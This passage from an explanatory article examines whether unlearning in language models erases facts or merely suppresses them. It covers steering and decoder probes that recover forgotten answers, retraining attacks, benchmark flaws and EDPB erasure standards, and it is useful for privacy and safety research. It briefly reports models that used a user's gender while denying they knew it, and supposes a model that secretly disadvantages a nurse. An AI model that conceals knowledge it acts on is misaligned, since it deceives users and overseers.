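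These arguments show that suppression is enough to satisfy the loss, but not that it occurs. In ordinary training, each update adjusts the weights in every layer, including the early ones. The arguments also don't cover RMU, which trains internal states directly instead of the probability of an answer.

### Where an answer takes shape

The worked example assumes that the model has found the answer before its final layer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in models that have not undergone unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the TOFU authors and a reference model on all but ten. They then had the reference model predict each token of the answers about those ten authors. At one layer, they replaced its internal state for the latest token with the state from the model fine-tuned on all the authors, and let the reference model's remaining layers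 finish the prediction.

On its own, the reference model predicted 61% of the tokens, probably because much of each answer repeats the question or uses standard phrases. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them. The reference model had never been trained on these authors, so the facts must already have been in the transplanted state, and the remaining layers only had to turn them into output.

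The transplant often worked from an intermediate layer onward, and this layer varied widely from one token to another. In those cases, training could stop the answer by altering only the later layers. Success at an intermediate layer is more informative than success at the last layer, where a transplant would almost always work because very little processing remains.

### What unlearning changes

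To find which layers unlearning changes, Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at every layer for the last token of each question, before and after training the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors. They compared the states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The states stayed very similar over the first two-thirds of the layers, although they changed somewhat more for Chinese. In the last third, the similarity fell sharply.

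Comparisons between languages gave a similar result. Before unlearning, an English question and its translation produced similar states in the early and middle layers, and these states diverged later as the model prepared to answer in different languages. After unlearning, the early and middle layers were still aligned across languages, and the main change was in the late layers. This may help explain why unlearning in one language can affect answers in another.

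Similar states in the early and middle layers don't prove that the model is retrieving the forgotten facts, as Xiang and colleagues point out. Even unrelated questions produced states with high cosine similarity, so the absolute values mean little. Early layers also do much of the processing needed to read the question, which a reference model would have to do as well. If its early states were just as similar to the original model's, the similarity would not be evidence that the forgotten facts remain.

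Xiang and colleagues compared the unlearned model with Qwen as it was before any training on TOFU, not with a reference model. They found that unlearning had not returned the model's states to what they were before that training. This is weak evidence of suppression, because a reference model would have been trained on the other 198 authors, so its states would also differ from the original Qwen's.

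Their other measurements suggest that early layers change too. For most languages, the distance between the average state before unlearning and the average state after it was about the same at every layer. The change specific to each question grew towards the output. Unlearning therefore seems to combine a general shift throughout the model with a more specific change near the end.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a change in the later layers of two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, that had unlearned a behaviour rather than facts. After unlearning, probes could still distinguish prompts from two contrasting conditions with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. At layer 8, the direction that separated the two sets of prompts had barely changed. At layer 56, the average position of one set along the original direction had moved from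 +176 to −171 in QwQ, and from +210 to −126 in R1. The models evidently still represented the difference between the prompts but processed it differently near the output. Telling two kinds of prompt apart is much easier than retrieving a fact, so this result doesn't show that hidden facts survive.

### Cancelling the general shift

If a general shift blocks the answers, cancelling it should bring them back. Xiang and colleagues tested this with steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's internal states while it runs. They needed a direction that represented unlearning but contained none of the forgotten facts.

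They obtained it from authors in the retain set. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they made a copy unlearn a different group of authors. They ran the same English questions about that group through the model and the copy, then averaged the differences between the states at each layer. Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one question and leaves what unlearning does in general. They then subtracted this direction from the states of the model that had unlearned the original authors:

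new state = h − α|h|g

Here h is the current state, |h| is its length, g is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. For English questions in Qwen, α was 0.5, so the subtracted vector was half as long as h. Xiang and colleagues applied the subtraction at three consecutive layers.

Steering restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It worked best in the middle and later layers, and a direction taken from English questions also recovered answers in the other four languages. Random directions of the same size recovered much less.

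Xiang and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the forget set to find the most an attacker could recover, so these figures are upper bounds and may overstate recovery on new questions. But choosing a strength and a few layers can't supply the answers to 40 questions about invented authors, so most of the recovered facts must have been in the weights. Some correct answers may have been guesses the model made once it stopped claiming ignorance. Steering a reference model the same way would show how many.

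The main experiments used models trained to say "I don't know", so the direction might mostly represent a tendency to decline. The results for gradient ascent and NPO are more informative because those methods don't rely on refusals. The table gives the best recovery scores that Xiang and colleagues found for Gemma after tuning the strength and layer for each language.

| Method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
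|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| NPO | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

Recovery was substantial in every language, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing a trained refusal. This is the strongest evidence from inside a model that unlearning can leave facts in place. The tests used small forget sets of two authors, which the models had learned through fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for larger sets or for facts learned in pretraining.

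### Probes that recover missing answers

Unlike steering, a probe reads a model's states without changing what the model does. Most probes choose among a few options, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* introduces one designed to write whole answers. For each layer of an unlearned model, the paper trains a separate output layer, or decoder, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's states. It trains each decoder on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tests it on the other 20%.

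One question about a BBC news story was what year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A Llama-2-7B model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, and another answered 2000 after unlearning with SimNPO. Decoders reading layer 28 of these models both produced 2005.

The difference was clearest when the task was to continue a news article word for word. NPO had cut the overlap between the model's output and the original text from 56.3% to 0.3%, but decoders at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text. On TOFU, almost all the methods left more of the forgotten information in the internal states than in the output. But TOFU was a poor test of knowledge that never reaches the output, because the share of the models' answers that implied the correct one had fallen only from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 22.4%.

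The decoders may also have learned some of the answers during their own training. A full output layer for the small Llama model used with TOFU has more than 200 million weights. The researchers split the forget set by question, so a decoder could probably be trained on some answers about an author and then tested on another question about the same author. An answer that mentions a book's title may give away the book's genre. Training the same decoders on a reference model would show how much they could answer without any surviving knowledge, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

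### Probes that find no more than the output

Other probes have found no knowledge beyond what the output already showed. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original Zephyr 7B answered 66.5% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. After unlearning with RMU, linear probes found no meaningful information about the right answer at any layer.

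Jang and colleagues also checked whether the RMU model preferred the right option without stating it. The model gave a valid letter for only 37% of the questions, and 39% of those letters were correct. For the remaining questions, the most probable of the four letters was correct 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing, so these probabilities showed no preference for the right option.

Changing the prompt recovered little knowledge after most of the unlearning methods, but a good deal after ELM. When the ELM model's answers improved, probes of its internal states also became more accurate, so the two measures gave similar results. Dingeto's recognition test, which also found nothing after RMU or NPO, is consistent with this.

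*Do LLMs Really Forget?* reaches a different conclusion about RMU on the same area of biology. Its decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO or SimNPO models, even though RMU had looked better on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe has to identify one option from a single state, while a decoder writes an answer token by token and can draw on a new state at each step. The decoder may therefore recover information that a linear probe misses, but it may also have learned some of its answers during its own training. These explanations are hard to separate without results for a reference model.

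Deeb and Roger took a model that had unlearned a set of dates through RMU, retrained it on other dates, and recovered most of the unlearned ones. Knowledge can evidently survive RMU, even when linear probes fail to find it. RMU disrupts the states that later layers receive, so those layers may never look up the fact, which can then remain in the weights without appearing in any state.

### What a probe can establish

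A probe can show that information is present in a model's states, but not that the model uses it. Xiang and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence of use than Dingeto's test with the recognition pattern, because the model itself produced the missing answers.

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes experiments with models that sort inputs into classes. After unlearning, the models no longer identified any examples of the forgotten class, but probes trained on their internal states still identified many. Probes also did well on a model retrained from scratch without that class, so their success on the unlearned models is not clear evidence of suppression.

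A probe can detect a class that the model never saw, and so can't have retained anything about, by using features the model learned for other classes. For example, a model trained on pictures of dogs and cats but never on foxes will represent ears, fur and snouts, and a probe trained on labelled pictures of foxes can combine these features to identify new pictures of foxes. Likewise, in the toxicity experiments with OLMo, the comparison between models mattered more than any single probe score.

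This problem is less serious for isolated facts. If a probe was never trained on Montenegro's genre or anything that implies it, the features it learned from other authors do little to help it predict that genre. Correct answers on enough such facts are good evidence that the facts survived, as long as the probe does no better than guessing on a reference model.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) quantifies the comparison by training several models from scratch without the forgotten data, each from a different random starting point, and running the same probe on each of them, layer by layer. The ProbeGap is the distance between the unlearned model's score and the retrained models' average. Suppose a probe identifies the forgotten class 92% of the time in the unlearned model, and 70%, 72% and 74% of the time in three retrained models. The gap is 20 points, much larger than the variation among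 the retrained models. A score of 50% in the unlearned model would also be suspicious, for the same reason as a negative residual access.

Using several retrained models matters because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different internal states. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses the range of models that retraining could produce as its standard, and stresses that a model's outputs can meet this standard even when its internal states don't.

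A probe that finds nothing in an unlearned model is weak evidence that nothing is there, unless the same kind of probe worked on the model before unlearning. In the study of QwQ and R1, the researchers also tried to predict from the models' states which prompts had originally led the models to show the unwanted behaviour. The probe performed barely above chance, so they concluded that they could not use these states to tell whether an early sign of the behaviour survived unlearning.

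Even a probe that worked before can fail because the information has moved to another layer or changed form. Researchers who test only one layer are especially likely to miss it. The traces of a first language in speech models were concentrated in the lowest four layers, while the answer about Elton John's party was found near the output.

### Training the internal states to forget

If unlearning objectives leave knowledge in the internal states because they constrain only the output, a natural remedy is to include those states in the objective. Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, does this separately for each token of a forgotten answer. It applies the model's own output layer to intermediate states to estimate the layer at which the token becomes readable, then trains the state at that layer to contain nothing that points towards the token.

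With ten authors to forget, TULIP's average p-value on the TOFU test was 0.89, compared with 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU, so its answers were much harder to distinguish from the reference model's. When asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi in 1975, the SimNPO and RMU models still gave the correct answer, Hina Ameen. The TULIP model answered "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong name as the reference model.

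TULIP's effect was less stable than these results suggest. When Kim and colleagues stored each weight with only 4 bits of precision, the p-value fell to 0.30. This still passes the test, but the drop shows that a small disturbance to the weights can undo some of the similarity to the reference model. Kim and colleagues suspect that TULIP's change is too localised to survive such coarse rounding. They did not retrain the model or look for the answers with new probes.

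*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes PARS, which trains decoders to find the forgotten answers at four layers while training the model to defeat them. The researchers then briefly retrained the models on part of the forget set. On the news articles, word-for-word overlap with the original text rose to 26.8% for models trained with PARS and 41.5% for those trained with NPO. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4%, so making the answers harder to decode gave no extra protection against retraining there.

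PARS also produced an unusually low score on TOFU. The researchers scored how likely the forgotten text was under the model, based on its least likely tokens, and counted a lower score as better forgetting. The score was −1.8 before unlearning, between −3.1 and −6.3 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. But a model that had never been trained on text about the authors described in TOFU would probably not give ordinary sentences about them such a low score, so the extreme score is itself evidence that the model was trained on the data.

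## What evidence a claim of unlearning needs

A developer who says a model has unlearned something could be making any of four claims, each of which needs a different test. The weakest is that the model no longer answers the questions someone tried. The developer might instead claim that the model won't answer however a user could reasonably ask, or that it relearns the material no faster than a reference model. The strongest claim is that nobody can tell the model apart from one trained without the data.

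### One deletion request

Suppose a nurse called Ines Falk asks a company to delete the information its chatbot has about her. (She and all the figures in this example are invented.) A German newspaper once reported on a disciplinary hearing that cleared her, and the chatbot tells people about the hearing. The company lists 20 facts from the report, writes five English questions about each and runs an unlearning method. It also has five reference models trained without any text about her.

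| Claim | Test | Unlearned model | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on the questions tried | 100 English questions | 0 correct | 2 correct |
| Silent by every reasonable route | 100 questions on the worst route, German | 46 correct | 3 correct |
| No faster to relearn | Updates needed to relearn the 20 facts | 45 | 120 |
| Indistinguishable from a model trained without the data | Probability of the correct answer in English | 0.001 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

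The English result supports a claim only about the questions tried, and the model could still answer other English questions correctly. If the 100 questions were a random sample of what users ask, a model that answered 3% of such questions correctly would have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 wrong (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Five wordings of the same fact are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

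Before unlearning, the model answered 80 of the German questions correctly, so its residual access in German is (46 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 56%. If nine other routes showed no residual access, the average over all ten would be below 6%. Anyone who claims silence by every reasonable route should therefore report the route with the most residual access and list every route they tried. For Falk, the routes should include every language the chatbot supports, multiple-choice questions, repeated attempts, and questions that describe the hearing and ask for the nurse's name.

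The company could repeat the unlearning in German and reduce the 46 correct answers to four. Even then, if the model relearned the facts in 45 updates instead of 120, the savings would be 62.5%. To test whether particular facts had survived, the company could retrain the models on 12 of the facts and ask about the other eight.

Distilling the model into a fresh one might remove the savings, but the fresh model would still avoid the correct answers. The reference models give those answers a probability of 0.06 to 0.11 because some facts about a nurse are easy to guess. A probability of 0.001 shows that the model has learned something about Falk, even if only which answers to avoid. Tests can disprove the claim that two models are indistinguishable but can't prove it, however many we run. The only sure way to meet that standard is to retrain the model without the data.

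Few companies could afford to train a reference model for every request. A cheaper control would be to invent several other nurses, write 20 similar facts about each, and compare how quickly the unlearned model learns those facts with how quickly it relearns the ones about Falk. Psychologists make a similar comparison when they test how easily someone learns forgotten words and new ones. This control can reveal savings, but it can't show what a reference model would have inferred about Falk.

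### Behavioural forgetting and privacy

Lizzo and Heck argue that developers who want to protect privacy often rely on the wrong kind of evidence. They say a model shows "behavioural forgetting" when it seems to have forgotten something in tests that use a fixed set of questions. Privacy requires what they call "information inaccessibility", which means nobody can recover the information by any of a specified set of methods.

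One study used its own method to make Llama 3 unlearn some of TOFU's invented authors in English, then compared the resulting model with a reference model in several languages. A p-value above 0.1 counted as a pass. The model passed in English (0.257), Italian (0.249), Spanish (0.197) and Hindi in Latin letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi's own script (0.040). After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but failed in English, Spanish and Italian. Bilingual reviewers had approved at least 93% of a sample of the translations in each language, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the differences.

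This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a failed test shows that the model differs from the reference model, but not that it still gives the forgotten answers. Models also failed the test in English after gradient ascent had damaged them so badly that they scored zero for general usefulness. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's usefulness score from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 in English, so damage may explain some of the failure in Hindi. Xiang and colleagues' model is better evidence for the same conclusion, because it still answered 92% of the Chinese questions after unlearning in English.

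Lizzo and Heck argue that a narrow test supports only a narrow claim, even if a developer has a sensible reason to use a fixed set of questions, such as the expense of broader testing. They recommend stating which routes each benchmark tested. That recommendation holds even if damage caused the failure in Hindi.

### Facts missing from the request

The example assumed that the company's list of 20 facts matched what the model knew about Falk. In practice, she can't see what the model has learned, and the company may not know either. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a request doesn't match a model's knowledge. For each of 20 TOFU authors, the researchers taught a model the answers to ten questions, then asked for only five to be unlearned. In a second run, the request also included five questions per author that the model had never learned to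 answer. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after gradient ascent.

| Facts | Before | Request covers known facts only | Request also covers unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only known facts, the facts it left out about an author lost hardly more probability than facts about unrelated authors. Their decline therefore came from general damage, not from unlearning that spread from one fact about an author to another. If Falk's request covered the hearing but not her former employer, the model would probably retain the information about the employer.

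Including facts the model didn't know in the unlearning request barely affected how well it forgot the requested facts it did know, but the probability of correct answers about other authors fell much further. Kim and colleagues explain that the model has no specific memory to erase for an unknown fact, so the training disturbs weights it uses for other answers. Gradient ascent may make this worse because it pushes hardest on answers that are already improbable.

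The researchers' remedy is to build the forget set from the model's own answers. They prompt it to state everything it can about a person, then to answer follow-up questions about details such as the publication year of a book. Another model splits the answers into single facts, and the researchers discard any that the first model doesn't repeat consistently.

This method can find only what the model expresses during the test. It would miss a fact that the model recognises but doesn't state, or states only in German. Measuring a receptive bilingual's vocabulary by asking them to talk would similarly miss the words they understand but don't use.

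### Choosing the text to forget for a song

When a publisher asks a company to stop its chatbot from reciting a song, it is clear which words the model should stop producing, but much less clear which training text taught it those words. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of training text for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. The song has spread to texts as varied as a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A song's words can also be older than the song, as in "Red Terror" by The Weeknd, which quotes a poem from 1910.

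Jha and colleagues collected 4,616 popular songs and 50 books and tested whether models would recite them. They gave a model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. If the probability was at least 0.001, they counted the passage as extractable. For each of six models, they then chose 50 works to unlearn and built two kinds of forget set. One used similar passages found by searching training text, and the other used the works themselves.

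With SimNPO as the unlearning method, the forget sets found by searching reduced the number of extractable passages by about 21% on average in the requested works and by 23% to 26% in other works, so the models hadn't forgotten the requested works in particular. Using the works themselves as forget sets reduced the number by 99.4% in the requested works, but also by 86.3% in the others. Most of the books were in the public domain, so much of that loss affected text that a company would have no copyright reason to suppress.

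The unlearning method mattered as much as the forget set. On three of the models, with forget sets from one of the searches, SimNPO reduced extractable passages in the requested works by 10.5% and RMU reduced them by 32.8%. UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, reduced them by 98.2%, but it also reduced extractable passages in other works by 83.5%.

A model that had largely stopped reciting anything would get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark that checked only the requested works. The 99.4% score is also inflated because the training and the test used the same passages.

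### How a benchmark can overstate success

Tests of factual knowledge can mislead in the same way. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), Peleg, Singh and colleagues made a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They trained it only on direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.

They then added two kinds of question to the test. Indirect questions ask for the same fact without naming the shuttle, for example by referring to "the disaster of January 1986". Reverse questions supply the fact and ask which shuttle or event it belongs to. The table gives the share of facts the model retained, counting a fact as retained if any of its questions elicited it.

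| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Direct, indirect and reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn++ (Peleg and colleagues' method) | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The indirect questions showed that the model still knew most of what RMU had seemed to remove. RMU seemed to work better than NPO when judged on direct questions alone.

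The reverse questions are harder to interpret. A model that has lost the figure of 73 seconds may still retain the fact that Challenger was the shuttle that broke apart after launch, which is enough to answer "Challenger". NPO's rise from 28% to 96% may therefore overstate how many separate facts survived. A comparison with a reference model would help settle this.

The narrow benchmark also missed damage to other knowledge, because its questions about what the model should keep came from the training data. NPO raised the model's score on those questions from 27.7% to 76.5%, but lowered its score on new questions about similar subjects from 36.0% to 20.8%. Scores on questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with the other three methods in the table. Some models could no longer say which letter is the first to appear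 twice in "Challenger".

Better training data repaired some of these failures. After Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a wider range of facts for the model to keep, the share of facts that survived NPO fell from 96% to 12%, but the share that survived RMU stayed at 100%. A poor result can therefore come from the data, the method or both, and testing a method with only one forget set can't show which.

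### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, which might matter when the source is a newspaper report. Article 17 doesn't specify what erasure means for a model's weights. It applies only to personal data, so a company might argue that its model contains none.

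The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed that argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The EDPB accepts that a model's weights can "absorb" personal data even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into the training, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

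By this standard, a model's silence on 100 English questions about Falk would be weak evidence. The EDPB adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Its standard also covers the whole model, so a model that had forgotten Falk would not be anonymous if it still held data about other people. Applying it to Falk's data alone seems a natural way to judge whether the company has erased them, but that is an interpretation, not a settled rule.

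The board returned to the subject in July 2026 with the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft covers anonymous data in general and expressly gives no guidance on legal duties to erase, but it contains a test very close to a comparison with a reference model.

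The test is whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data. If nobody can trace how the inference arose, the EDPB suggests producing the supposedly anonymous data twice, once with the person's record and once without it. If the same inference works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge or from data about other people. By this reasoning, a correct guess about Falk isn't evidence that her data survived if a reference model would make the same guess.

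The draft also covers cases where someone can tell that a person's record was in the original data. In one of its examples, the data came from members of a rowing club, so learning that Alex's record was included reveals that Alex is a member. An unlearned model could cause a similar leak. If it gives the correct answers about Falk an unnaturally low probability, an investigator might infer that the company trained on her data and later tried to remove it. Falk therefore has a practical reason to care whether the model resembles one that never read about her.

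A second draft from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), deals with collecting training text from the internet. According to Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board acknowledges in this draft that what a model has learned can't easily be unlearned today.

### Matching the claim to the purpose

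A company that wants its chatbot to stop reciting a song needs the model to withhold the lyrics under every reasonable method of eliciting them. The model doesn't have to forget the song, and users may still want to ask what the lyrics are about. Even matching a reference model wouldn't guarantee that the chatbot never recites the song. Jha and colleagues point out that models can complete some texts word for word when their training data contained no exact copy.

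The company also has to decide how low the chance of the model reciting a passage must be. If the chance is 0.001 on each try, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once. A chatbot with millions of users may need a much lower limit.

If a company publishes a model's weights, training the model not to output certain material offers little protection, because anyone can retrain it. The company needs to show at least that the model relearns the material no faster than a reference model does. For dangerous knowledge, it also needs to show how much retraining an attacker would need.

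To satisfy a person's right to erasure, a model must do more than stop stating the data, because the EDPB's standard covers extraction from the weights as well as answers to questions. Much better evidence that Falk's data are gone would come from comparing how easily the model relearns them with how easily a reference model learns them, or with how easily the model learns a control such as the invented nurses. The natural goal is a model that nobody can tell apart from one that was never trained on the data.

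### When suppression is enough

Many companies keep their models' weights private and offer access only through a website or an app. They could reply that removal is unnecessary because users can't retrain the model or inspect its internal states. If the model never reveals the information it was trained to forget, and a filter checks its answers, what remains in the weights may not matter to users.

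This reply has some support in law. The EDPB accepts that authorities may require less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one anybody can download. Its draft also treats effective security as a reason to think some ways of reaching the data are unlikely.

But the board doesn't consider restricted access enough. Under its opinion, authorities should also consider direct access to the model, including after an unintended disclosure. The opinion notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent extraction from its weights. The draft mentions rogue employees and criminals among those who might obtain data. It also warns against treating a contractual ban as a legal one, so terms of use that forbid users to extract personal data would not be enough.

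Later training by the company, or fine-tuning by its customers, could also bring unlearned material back, though it doesn't always. When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to make a small Llama model unlearn four subjects one after another, none of the facts about the first three had returned by the end. A company that relies on suppression should still repeat its tests after every update, and should also test relearning if customers can fine-tune the model.

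If people can use the model only through a well-tested service, suppression is probably enough for song lyrics, because the harm comes from reciting them. It may also be a reasonable defence against users who ask for dangerous information, as long as nobody steals the weights.

Stopping the model from mentioning the hearing is not enough for Falk, because a model can use knowledge that it never states. Cywiński and colleagues' models gave advice based on the user's gender while denying that they knew it. If a hospital used the company's model to rank job applications, the model might rank Falk lower because of the hearing without mentioning it. No question about the hearing would reveal this, and a filter on the answers would have nothing to remove.

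The company could test for such an effect by giving the model pairs of identical applications, one under Falk's name and one under another nurse's, and varying which comes first. Suppose the unlearned model ranks Falk's application lower in 68 of 100 pairs, and a reference model does so in 51. Although the unlearned model would not mention the hearing, what it learned about Falk in training would probably still be keeping her from getting jobs.
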